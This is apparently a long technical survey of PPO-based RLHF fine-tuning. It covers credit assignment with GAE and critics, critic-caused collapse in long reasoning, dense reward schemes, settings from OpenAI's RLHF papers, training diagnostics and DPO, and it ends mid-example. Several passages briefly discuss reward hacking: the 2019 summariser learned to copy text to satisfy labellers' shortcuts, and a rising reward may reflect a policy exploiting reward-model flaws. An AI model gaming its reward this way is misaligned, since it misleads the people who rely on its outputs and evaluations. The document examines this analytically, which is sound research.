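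$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy at the latest reset and $\eta$ grows as the penalty weakens. This is the same exponential rule that favoured the best action in the bandit problems. If training comes close enough to each target, the probability of a best response stays, for most prompts, at least half of what it was in the starting model, and the policy approaches the highest possible reward.

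The paper applies this to two versions of PPO. One of them, PPO-NoClip, has the resets and the KL penalty but no clipping. The paper analyses it for a simplified model class, in which training adjusts one layer of weights on top of fixed features and the reward is linear in those features. The number of samples and gradient steps PPO-NoClip needs then grows only polynomially with the difficulty of the problem. In this setting, the KL penalty alone keeps the ratios bounded, and clipping adds no further benefit in theory.

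PPO-Lite covers more general policies and adds clipping, which limits how much any one sample can count. As a result, the number of samples needed no longer depends on how large the ratios become. But the theorem assumes that the policy class contains each target and that some procedure solves each stretch of training almost perfectly. The theorem doesn't provide such a procedure, and clipping may make one harder to find because it puts kinks in the objective.

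The clipping band in PPO-Lite also applies to whole responses instead of single tokens. With the recommended penalty, it runs from $e^{-2}$ to $e^{2}$, or about 0.14 to 7.4. For a 50-token reply, that corresponds to an average ratio per token between 0.96 and 1.04. So the theorem doesn't justify the usual token-level band of 0.8 to 1.2, although it does suggest tightening the band when the KL penalty is stronger.

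Resetting the reference has a drawback in RLHF that the theory omits because it treats the reward as the true goal. If the policy reaches each target exactly, after $T$ resets it is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}\,e^{T\eta r}$, where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model. This is also the best policy under a single fixed penalty $T$ times weaker, so repeated resets let the policy drift further from the starting model. That drift is how the policy reaches the optimum when a program checks the answers. When the reward comes from a reward model, however, a fixed reference keeps the policy near the kind of text that people compared, and resets gradually remove that protection.

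## How does one score at the end of a response reach the tokens that earned it?

PPO passes a final score back to earlier tokens in two ways. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) gives every token a direct share of the score, which shrinks with the token's distance from the end. The critic predicts the final score at each token, so a good choice earns credit immediately by raising the prediction. The direct share is large enough to learn from in a short reply, but in a response of thousands of tokens, almost all the credit depends on the critic. PPO has collapsed when the critic's initial predictions were badly wrong, even with clipping on.

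Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions earned a later reward. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) introduced GAE to make this easier for simulated robots learning to run and stand up.

### From prediction errors to advantages

Let $V(s_t)$ be the critic's prediction, just before token $t$, of the reward still to come. Without discounting, the one-step prediction error is

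$$\delta_t = R_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The error is positive when a token brings more reward than the critic expected or raises the critic's estimate of the reward still to come. After the last token, no reward remains to be predicted, so $V$ is zero.

Adding up $k$ consecutive errors cancels the predictions in between and leaves

$$\hat{A}_t^{(k)} = R_t + \dots + R_{t+k-1} + V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)$$

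With a small $k$, this estimate relies mostly on the critic, and with a large $k$ it relies on the rewards that actually followed. GAE averages the estimates for all $k$, with weights proportional to $\lambda^{k-1}$, and the average simplifies to

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

If the critic predicts zero everywhere and there is no KL penalty, every error is zero except the last, which equals the score. A token $k$ steps before the end then receives $\lambda^k$ times the score.

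| Steps before the end | Share at λ = 0.95 | Share at λ = 0.99 | Share at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 97% | 100% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 100% |
| 52 | 7% | 59% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 100% |
| 1,000 | practically nothing | 0.004% | 100% |

In "Talk to her", the first word is three steps from the end marker and receives most of the score, but the first token of a 53-token TL;DR summary receives only 7% of it.

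The KL penalty is the only part of the reward that arrives at every token, and it contains no human judgement. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it gives the policy no information about how to earn a higher score. The penalty can also outweigh the score at tokens far from the end. If a response scores 2 points, a token 100 steps before the end receives about 0.012 points. The KL penalty on "Talk" in the earlier example was 0.020. A penalty of that size on the distant token would make the update lower the token's probability, even though the response was good.

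### What an accurate critic adds

Suppose instead that the critic predicts the score correctly at every point. It predicts 1.0 before the reply begins, 1.2 after "Talk", and 1.9 after "her". The reply then scores 2.0.

| Token | Prediction before | Prediction or score after | Advantage at λ = 0 | At λ = 0.95 | At λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| to | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
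| her | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| end marker | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At $\lambda = 0$, most of the credit goes to "her", the word that made the advice good, because the prediction rises there. This would be true even if another thousand tokens followed. At $\lambda = 1$, "to" gets as much credit as "her". The excess credit for "to" averages out over many responses, so a higher $\lambda$ makes the training signal noisier but doesn't bias it.

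An inaccurate critic reverses the preference. If its prediction before token $t$ is wrong by $e_t$, the advantage changes by

$$-e_t + (1-\lambda)\big(e_{t+1} + \lambda\,e_{t+2} + \lambda^2\,e_{t+3} + \dots\big)$$

The first term is the same whichever token the policy chooses, so on average it doesn't favour one token over another, but the terms in brackets depend on the choice. Suppose the critic expects half a point too much from any reply that opens with an apology. At $\lambda = 0$, apologising earns an extra half point of advantage whatever the final score. Training the critic on real scores should eventually correct the mistake, but until then it pushes the policy towards apologising.

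At $\lambda = 1$ the bracketed terms vanish. Schulman and colleagues prove that this setting gives an unbiased gradient however bad the critic is, but adds noise. They consider bias the worse problem, because more samples reduce noise, while a biased method can settle on a poor solution even with unlimited data.

### How a bad critic made PPO collapse

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) studied PPO on long responses. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, without a KL penalty. A program gave 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. As is common in RLHF, they set $\lambda$ to 0.95 and started the critic as a copy of a reward model. Accuracy fell as soon as training began, and the responses became much shorter.

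The copied critic was one cause. A reward model learns to score only the end marker, and its outputs at earlier positions tended to be lower, apparently because the text there is incomplete. A critic copied from it therefore predicts a rising score as the response goes on, even when the expected final score hasn't changed, and each rise counts as a positive prediction error. If the prediction climbs by 0.01 per token, then at $\lambda = 0.95$ a token far from the end gains a false advantage of about 0.2, and one five steps from the end gains about 0.045. By comparison, a final score of 1 point directly adds only 0.006 to the advantage of a token 100 steps from the end.

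Early tokens therefore looked better than late ones, and the policy learned to write less, probably because of normalisation. PPO software commonly subtracts the batch average from the advantages, which would make the late tokens of long responses look worse than average.

Yuan and colleagues also blame the way the score decays with distance from the end in the critic's training. The critic's target for each token is the advantage plus the critic's previous prediction for that token. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the real score has a weight of 0.6% in the target for a token 100 tokens from the end, and nearly all the rest comes from the critic's own predictions. Information about the score can still reach earlier tokens in stages, as predictions near the end improve and feed into the targets for the tokens before them. But each stage reaches back only about 20 tokens, and the policy changes in the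 meantime.

Their method, Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), changes two things. Before reinforcement learning starts, the team freezes the policy, samples responses from it and trains the critic on their actual scores. During reinforcement learning, the critic uses $\lambda = 1$ while the policy keeps a lower value. With responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, accuracy on the AIME was as follows:

| Method | Accuracy |
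|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| VC-PPO without separate λ values | 29.4% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% |

At a limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. The paper's introduction reports an improvement from 5.6 to 49.0, but those two scores were measured at different token limits, so the table gives the like-for-like gain.

The amount of critic pretraining also affected accuracy. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 pretraining steps, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the longest pretraining overfitted the critic.

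The table is weaker evidence for the decay diagnosis than it seems. The run without separate $\lambda$ values has the same AIME scores as a run in which critic and policy both used $\lambda = 1$, so the two are probably the same run. In that case, the drop to 29.4% shows the harm from noisy policy updates. A test of the decay would have to use $\lambda = 0.95$ for both critic and policy.

The same series of runs qualifies Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that $\lambda = 1$ worked best in dialogue. With the critic's $\lambda$ fixed at 1, the policy scored 34.3% when its own $\lambda$ was 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. Relying on the critic seems to help once the critic is properly trained and responses are long enough for noise to be a serious problem. The dialogue replies were far shorter, so there would have been much less noise to remove.

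### Where later versions put their trust

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, combined VC-PPO's remedies with Clip-Higher and several other changes. On the 2024 AIME, their model scored 60%, against 5% for ordinary PPO and 50% for DAPO, which has no critic. They then removed each change in turn from the full recipe:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60% |
| Without critic pretraining | 11% |
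| Without separate λ values | 33% |
| Without adjusting λ to length | 45% |
| Without Clip-Higher | 46% |
| Without any one of the other three changes | 53% to 55% |

The three changes involving the critic or $\lambda$ made the largest differences. The drop to 33% is also better evidence for the decay diagnosis, since *VAPO* attributes it to the score fading as it propagates back through long responses. Without pretraining, the model collapsed as ordinary PPO had, even with every other improvement in place.

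The failed runs used clipping, PPO's usual safeguard against large updates, but this did not keep training stable. The advantages were wrong, so the updates pointed in the wrong direction, and a series of small steps in that direction was enough to ruin the policy.

VAPO's rule for the policy's $\lambda$ in a response of $l$ tokens is

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}$$

This gives 0.95 at 400 tokens, 0.98 at 1,000 and 0.998 at 10,000. Each advantage therefore covers roughly the next 5% of the response, from 20 tokens at the shortest of these lengths to 500 at the longest. The first token's direct share of the score is still only about $e^{-20}$, or two billionths, at any of these lengths, so the critic has to carry the credit over longer distances. The rule also suits only long responses. For a 53-token summary, $\lambda$ would be 0.62, and below 20 tokens it would be negative.

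*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* depends on the critic even more. In ordinary PPO, much of the hardware sits idle while the longest responses in a batch finish. This version stops generation after 8,000 tokens, updates the policy and lets unfinished responses continue in the next round, up to 24,000 tokens. An unfinished response has no score, so its advantages come entirely from changes in the critic's predictions. The method reuses the previous prediction for the missing one at the cut, assuming that a single token rarely changes the expected score much. It trains the critic only on finished responses and their scores.

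The model reached 62% on the same examination, and training took 60% less time than a PPO run that reached similar accuracy. A policy can evidently learn from the critic's predictions alone for part of a response, as long as real outcomes are used to correct the critic. In all three ByteDance studies, a program supplied those outcomes. In RLHF, the critic would learn to predict the reward model's score, including the errors in that score.

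### How accurate are critics?

A critic can support good training even if its value estimates for individual tokens are inaccurate. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) measured the critic's accuracy in a 7-billion-parameter model learning to solve mathematics problems. They generated 256 continuations from each step in a solution and treated the share that ended in a correct answer as the true value.

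PPO's critic came within 0.05 of the true value at most about 65% of the time, and less often early in training. In a second test, Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps and checked whether the critic rated the best one highest. For most of training, it did little better than chance. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. They suggest that the critic had memorised how solutions begin, whereas later steps vary more.

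Explained variance, the usual check, would not have revealed this. It measures the share of the variation in final rewards that the critic's predictions account for, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9, which looks healthy. But a critic can reach a high value by learning which problems are easy and which are hard, whereas credit assignment requires it to compare steps within the same problem.

VinePPO replaces the critic with sampling. At each step it generates nine continuations and uses their average reward as the prediction. The step's advantage is the change from one prediction to the next. The predictions are noisiest at a true value of 0.5, where accuracy matters most, with a standard error of about 0.17. The noise almost disappears at values near 0 or 1, which helps explain why the predictions were within 0.05 of the truth 70% to 90% of the time.

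Each VinePPO round took up to twice as long as PPO's with the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long with the 1.1-billion-parameter model. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy 1.5 and 3 times faster overall, respectively. Kazemnejad and colleagues say the PPO and VinePPO runs differ only in how they estimate values, but PPO used $\lambda = 1$, at which the critic serves only as a baseline, while VinePPO used the one-step difference. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of locating credit well. Improving the critic while keeping $\lambda = 1$ might have helped less.

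### Treating the response as one action

If critics are this unreliable, it may be better to drop them and treat the whole response as one action. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, observe that people usually find it hard to score part of a response, so they compare complete ones. Mathematics is an exception, because partly correct solutions can earn partial credit. On this view, a critic and GAE add token-level detail that is not in the human labels.

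Wu and colleagues also object to PPO's dependence on the absolute level of the scores, which the reward model's training leaves arbitrary. If every response to a prompt scores five points higher, PPO's critic has to learn that shift before its advantage estimates are accurate. Their method samples two responses to a prompt and learns only from the difference between their scores, so any shared shift cancels.

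Treating the response as one action gives every token the full advantage. This is the same as GAE at $\lambda = 1$ with a value prediction that stays constant throughout the response. The score doesn't decay, and critic errors can't distort it. The gradient is correct on average because tokens that don't matter appear in both good and bad responses, so their credit cancels.

This cancelling requires many responses, though. If 50 independent choices contribute equally to a score, each accounts for 2% of its variation, and the policy needs roughly 50 times as many responses to learn the effect of one choice as it would if that choice alone determined the score. The RLOO results suggest that short replies involve few enough choices for this to work well.

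The single-action approach can work even when responses are long. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, and with responses of up to 8,000 tokens it still beat ordinary PPO by 30 percentage points. VC-PPO beat GRPO by 6 points, and by 10 at the longer length limit. Equal credit is far better than credit from a bad critic and somewhat worse than credit from a well-trained one. For a team running RLHF on replies of a few hundred tokens, the gain from a well-trained critic probably doesn't justify training and storing another large model.

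### Getting more signal out of each response

Another way to shorten the distance between tokens and rewards is to supply rewards earlier. Most directly, people can mark which sentences or steps are good or bad. Chan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that finer-grained rewards produce better language models, but note that such labels require much more detailed work from raters. The labels also introduce a new kind of error. If the reasoning goes wrong three sentences before the mistake becomes visible, a rater may mark the later sentence, and training would then penalise the wrong tokens.

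Chan and colleagues' method, Attention Based Credit, needs no new labels. When a reward model scores a response, its last layer assigns an attention weight $\alpha_t$ to each token $t$. The method divides the score $r$ among the tokens, giving each one $\alpha_t r$. These shares add up to the original score, so the best policy stays the same.

The team compared this method with ordinary PPO and with an equal split over all tokens. These are the average scores from the reward model during training:

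| Task | Score at the end only | Equal split | Split by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

An AI judge preferred the attention-trained dialogue model's responses to ordinary PPO's 69% of the time. But the equal split achieved 86% of the gain in reward in dialogue, even though it carries no information about which tokens mattered. Much of the benefit there therefore seems to come from overcoming the decay. When Chan and colleagues forced the film reviews to be longer, up to 160 tokens, runs with a single final score often failed, while all the methods that spread the reward stayed stable. They didn't search extensively for settings that might have prevented the failures.

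Splitting the score can also misplace credit. PPO credits a token only with rewards that arrive from that token onwards, so under an equal split, the last token of a 100-token response is credited with 1% of the score even if it decided whether the answer was right. Splitting by attention can reward bad passages, because attention weights are never negative and every passage that attracts attention in a high-scoring response therefore gets a positive reward. Chan and colleagues add that making the reward easier to optimise could worsen over-optimisation, although they saw no sign of this.

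*RED* (2024) instead rewards each token with the change in the reward model's score when that token is added. This allows negative rewards, but it relies on the reward model's mid-response outputs, which the TL;DR reproduction found to be meaningless. While the critic still predicts zero, RED's rewards produce exactly the same advantages as a final score combined with a critic copied from the reward model. Yuan and colleagues blame starting with such a copied critic for the collapse described above, in which responses shrink. The harm may be small in short replies, where fewer false rises can accumulate.

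Recent methods limit the effect of such errors. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) starts from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and estimates how strongly each token influenced the step's score. It rewards influential tokens more in a good step and penalizes them more in a bad one. The step's score serves as a baseline, so a few wrong estimates can't dominate the update. A version that also used the direction of each token's influence did worse, even though the direction should in principle add information. The estimates may be good enough to find the important tokens but not to tell whether each one raised or lowered the score.

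*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) deals with tasks that have several rewards, such as writing database queries. It weights each reward's advantage by

$$w_t = (1-\beta) + \beta\,\frac{q_t}{\bar{q}}$$

where $q_t$ is the token's estimated relevance to that reward, $\bar{q}$ is the average relevance in the response, and $\beta$ here is the share of the advantage that follows relevance. With $\beta = 0.5$, a token three times as relevant as average gets a weight of 2, and an irrelevant one still gets 0.5. Every token keeps part of the uniform credit in case the relevance estimate is wrong, and $\beta$ starts at zero and rises during early training.

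Grouping tokens into larger actions needs no estimate of relevance. *MA-RLHF* (2024) does this with human feedback and calls the groups "macro actions". If a 1,000-token response consists of 20 groups of 50 tokens, the first group is 19 steps from the end and receives 38% of the score at $\lambda = 0.95$. VinePPO also assigns one advantage to all the tokens in a reasoning step, so it reduced training time without separate credit for every token. However, good and bad choices in the same group receive the same credit, and the result depends on where the group boundaries fall.

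### Conversations and agents

The distance between a token and the score is much greater when a model acts as an agent, using software tools over many turns. An agent that makes 50 tool calls of 200 tokens each writes 10,000 tokens before it gets a score. With $\lambda = 0.95$ per token, the first call receives almost none of the final signal directly. If each call counts as one action, the first call receives 8%.

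Sampling continuations, as VinePPO does, is also harder here. With plain text, the software can return to any point by feeding the model the same tokens. An agent may have since sent an email or changed a database, so the software would have to restore the whole environment first. In a conversation, a real user can't give nine independent replies to the same message. A learned critic avoids these replays, but it has to predict how tools and people will respond as well as what the policy will write. The evidence that critics can assign credit across thousands of tokens comes mainly from mathematics, where the policy writes the entire response, so it may not transfer to agents.

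## What has made PPO fine-tuning work in practice?

PPO has worked when teams combined it with a KL penalty, small learning rates and a reward model trained on carefully collected comparisons. Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI published three projects in which human judges preferred the output of PPO-trained models, often by wide margins. These projects show that PPO could produce these gains, but not that it was necessary. One team found that picking the best of many samples gave summaries of similar quality at the same reward.

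### The first experiments with GPT-2

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In one set of tasks, the model continued book excerpts in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Labellers picked the best of four continuations, a reward model learned from their choices, and PPO trained the language model on two million samples.

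Labellers preferred the model trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness. Training on 20,000 choices brought no clear further gain. The team also trained a model to score highly on a classifier of positive product reviews, and the model trained on human choices beat it in 77% of comparisons. Both models were trained with reinforcement learning, so this result is evidence for the value of the human data, not of PPO.

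The classifier allowed a better test of PPO as an optimiser. Because the team could compute the classifier's score for any text, they could also work out the best possible policy for a given KL penalty:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Researchers estimated the optimal policy's reward by sampling and compared it with the reward PPO achieved on a smaller model. After two million continuations, PPO's reward was still well below the optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap. Each continuation was only 24 tokens long, which makes credit assignment fairly easy.

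On the summarising tasks, the PPO model trained with 60,000 labels mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred its Reddit summaries to a supervised model's 97% of the time and to the human-written summaries 96% of the time. But an untrained method that copies the first three sentences of a post beat the PPO model 55% to 45%.

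Copying is an easy way for a summary to be accurate, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked for copying as a shortcut. On four-way choices between Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with the labellers only 46% of the time, compared with about 60% among themselves. PPO optimised the reward successfully, but the people who confirmed the gain were the same labellers whose shortcuts the model had learned to satisfy, so their confirmation was only as reliable as their labelling.

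### Better labels and larger models

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to the Reddit posts with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. They trained their labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room and collected comparisons in large batches, whereas the 2019 team had gathered labels continuously during training. On a sample of pairs, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. This isn't directly comparable with the 46% from 2019, because labellers then chose among four options instead of two, so guessing would have given 25% agreement instead of 50%.

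Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. They preferred the larger PPO model's summaries about 65% of the time, even after a correction for their greater length. Length explained roughly a third of that model's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

The improvement over 2019 can't be attributed to any one change, because the team changed the model size, the labelling, the starting point and the critic together. The comparison with supervised models doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either, because the PPO models benefited from about 65,000 human comparisons, which took thousands of hours to collect, while the supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had already written. Stiennon and colleagues lacked the resources to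 put the same effort into collecting high-quality demonstrations, so nobody knows how much those would have narrowed the gap.

Their test of best-of-N sampling is more informative about PPO. In this method, the supervised model writes $N$ summaries, the reward model scores them, and the software keeps the one with the highest score. No reinforcement learning takes place. The KL divergence from the supervised model is

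$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

or about 5.2 nats for $N = 512$. The final PPO policies were much further away, at 14 nats for the larger model and 18 for the smaller one. When the team compared best-of-N and PPO policies with the same average reward, labellers judged their summaries to be of similar quality, although the paper doesn't show the data. PPO had moved further from the supervised model to get there.

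Best-of-N could therefore also turn this reward model into better summaries, but PPO may have been more practical. Best-of-N requires generating and scoring $N$ summaries for every request, while PPO uses most of its compute once, during training (about 320 GPU-days for the larger model). That's a strong reason to train the policy for a product with many users, but it would also apply to REINFORCE or RLOO, so it isn't specific to PPO.

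### InstructGPT

InstructGPT's best-known result is its 85% win rate over GPT-3, but part of that gap comes from how people prompt the older model. The win rate fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. InstructGPT's 73% win rate over the 175-billion-parameter supervised model better shows what the PPO stage added. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, and those models won only 27% and 30% of comparisons with the same supervised model.

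The evaluation of InstructGPT addressed the problem seen in 2019 in two ways. First, labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. Second, labellers put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. So the model had not just learned the habits of one group following one set of instructions. InstructGPT also invented information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) in tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the text provided.

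The PPO stage took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute for the largest model, about 12 times as much as supervised fine-tuning but less than 2% of the 3,640 needed to pretrain GPT-3.

These results are good evidence that preference training improved on imitation. But the PPO models also drew on comparisons for 33,000 prompts and on additional unlabelled prompts, and the human evaluations included no other method of optimising the same reward model. PPO was sufficient here, as in the earlier projects, but Ahmadian and colleagues' later results with RLOO suggest that a simpler optimiser might have been sufficient too.

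### The settings around the clipped loss

All three projects kept PPO's clipped loss, but they surrounded it with other controls, and some of these changed as the models grew:

| Setting | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters of the largest policy | 774 million | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
| Responses sampled in training | 2 million | 1 million | 256,000 |
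| Responses per round | 512 or 1,024 | 256 or 512 | 512 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| KL coefficient, main text tasks | 0.03 for Reddit posts | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The learning rate matters most on the first gradient step of each round, where clipping can't help. Stiennon and colleagues trained their 6.7-billion-parameter policy with an initial rate of 0.000007, a quarter of the rate used for supervised training of the same model, and lowered it steadily. Policies for the simulated robots typically used a rate of about 0.0003, although rates for such different networks aren't strictly comparable. The InstructGPT team started at a tenth of the full rate and raised it over the first ten rounds. They also kept a moving average of the policy's weights over roughly the last hundred updates, which reduces the effect of any one batch.

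The number of passes limits how stale a batch can become. These runs took several update steps per batch, although *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) states that PPO needs new samples for every step. The 2019 policy took four steps, one for each pass. InstructGPT made only one pass but took eight steps, one for each minibatch, and clipping could act on the last seven. Using each response only once still avoids repeatedly pushing the same tokens in the same direction.

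Reward normalisation keeps the balance between the score and the KL penalty from depending on the reward model's scale. If the scores double while $\beta$ stays the same, the penalty becomes half as strong relative to the score. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled the reward model so that its scores for the original model's text had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Normalising advantages keeps the size of the policy gradient from depending on the units of the score, but it rescales reward and penalty together, so it can't correct a bad balance between them. It can also magnify noise when all the responses in a batch are about equally good.

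Even with a normalised reward, a fixed $\beta$ didn't guarantee a fixed amount of drift. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. For some experiments they chose a target divergence and adjusted $\beta$ after each round:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e), \qquad e = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right)$$

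If the target is 10 nats and the policy has reached 15, the relative error is 0.5. The formula clips this to 0.2, so $\beta$ rises by 2%. At that rate, $\beta$ takes 35 rounds to double. The controller makes runs easier to compare, but it's too slow to stop a sudden collapse.

If the critic and the policy share a network, training the critic can directly damage the policy. The critic's errors are large at the start of training, and correcting them changes weights the policy also uses. Stiennon and colleagues gave the critic its own network, and PPO reached a clearly higher reward than with a shared one. They started the critic as a copy of the reward model. Yuan and colleagues later blamed that choice for collapse in long mathematical reasoning, but it evidently did no serious harm with summaries of fewer than 50 tokens.

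### Keeping the abilities the model already had

PPO made InstructGPT worse at several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The KL penalty should have limited this kind of loss, since it keeps the policy near the supervised model. When Ouyang and colleagues strengthened the penalty, however, the reward fell considerably and two of the reading tests still didn't fully recover. They got better results by adding ordinary language modelling to the objective:

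$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data, and $\gamma$ is the weight of this term, not a discount factor. They set $\gamma$ to 27.8 and trained on eight pretraining passages for every response the policy generated.

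The KL penalty and the pretraining term apply to different text. The KL penalty applies to the policy's responses to customers' prompts, and the policy can stay close to the reference there while getting worse at translation. The pretraining term trains it to keep predicting other kinds of text well. Adding this term reduced the drops in performance on all the tests, and the model scored higher than GPT-3 on one of them, HellaSwag. It still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. Labellers' preferences hardly changed, so the term reduced these drops with little loss of the quality that PPO was meant to improve. This also means that measuring human preference alone would not have revealed the drops.

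Some of the most important precautions came before PPO started. Stiennon and colleagues trained three to ten reward models with different random seeds and kept the one that did best on held-out comparisons. InstructGPT's reward model quickly overfit when it was trained for more than one pass over the comparisons.

Some parts of this recipe have stronger evidence than others. The separate critic and the pretraining data were each tested directly, but Stiennon and colleagues chose their PPO learning rates from "small amounts of experimentation" and a rough extrapolation across model sizes. Not every setting in these papers is a proven safeguard, and the same values may not work on a new task.

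### Why other teams found PPO difficult

PPO remained hard to use even after teams published their settings. In 2023, researchers at Fudan University and ByteDance wrote in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* that RLHF training often failed repeatedly and that stable training was still a puzzle. They attributed PPO's sensitivity to settings to sparse rewards and inefficient exploration among so many possible words. Failed runs were also expensive, which discouraged teams from running enough experiments to learn what worked.

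The Fudan team's paper identifies policy constraints as the key to making PPO work. These include both clipping and penalties for moving away from an earlier policy. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* cites both kinds when it describes this finding, but then says that the clipped objective "mechanically enforced" PPO's stability. The finding doesn't support attributing that stability to clipping alone. The Fudan team's own version, PPO-max, combines implementation choices adjusted to work together, and the team reports that it allowed longer training than ordinary PPO on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

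Huang and colleagues' reproduction of the Reddit experiments had mixed results. Their largest policy did well, but two runs of their smallest one degenerated. A training recipe can be reproducible on average and still fail for particular seeds, which a report of a single successful run would not show.

### Which measurements give warning

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, from a team at Fudan, recommends tracking the policy's KL divergence from the supervised model, the length of its responses and its perplexity, because these are better indicators of whether training is stable than the reward or the training loss. Perplexity measures how uncertain the policy is about its next token. A perplexity of 1 means complete certainty, and 10 means as much uncertainty as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

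PPO pushes the reward up whether the text is improving or the policy is exploiting a flaw in the reward model, so a rising reward curve can't distinguish between the two. The policy loss is an even less useful measure of quality. If the software normalises the advantages to average zero, the clipped objective starts every round at zero, however good or bad the policy has become.

Several failures described earlier would have shown up in these measurements. KL divergence was high in the two degenerate Reddit runs, responses got shorter when PPO collapsed on long reasoning problems, and they got longer under clipped RLOO.

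None of these signals has a universal danger level, though. Stiennon and colleagues' successful policies also wrote longer summaries and moved 14 to 18 nats from their starting point, yet people liked the results. A sudden change is a reason to stop and read samples, because a team can't otherwise tell a useful change in style from the start of a collapse.

### PPO and direct preference optimization

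Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids most of this machinery. It starts from the formula for the best possible policy that Ziegler and colleagues had used to test PPO. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Replacing $\pi_{\text{opt}}$ with the policy in training turns the remaining term into a score that needs no separate reward model:

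$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The loss for each comparison is then the one used to train a reward model, with $s_\theta$ in place of $r_\phi$:

$$-\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

DPO training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, much as in supervised learning. It uses no critic, no clipping and no sampling during training. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes DPO as more efficient than PPO in computing, speed and engineering effort. According to the paper, the main difference in their data is that PPO learns from responses the current policy has just generated, while DPO learns from a fixed set produced in advance.

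*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) uses a small example to show why this can matter. There are three possible responses, and the reference policy never gives the third. Suppose that people have compared only the first two and prefer the first. These two policies both reduce the DPO loss to its minimum:

| Policy | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
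| Permitted by DPO | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Found by PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

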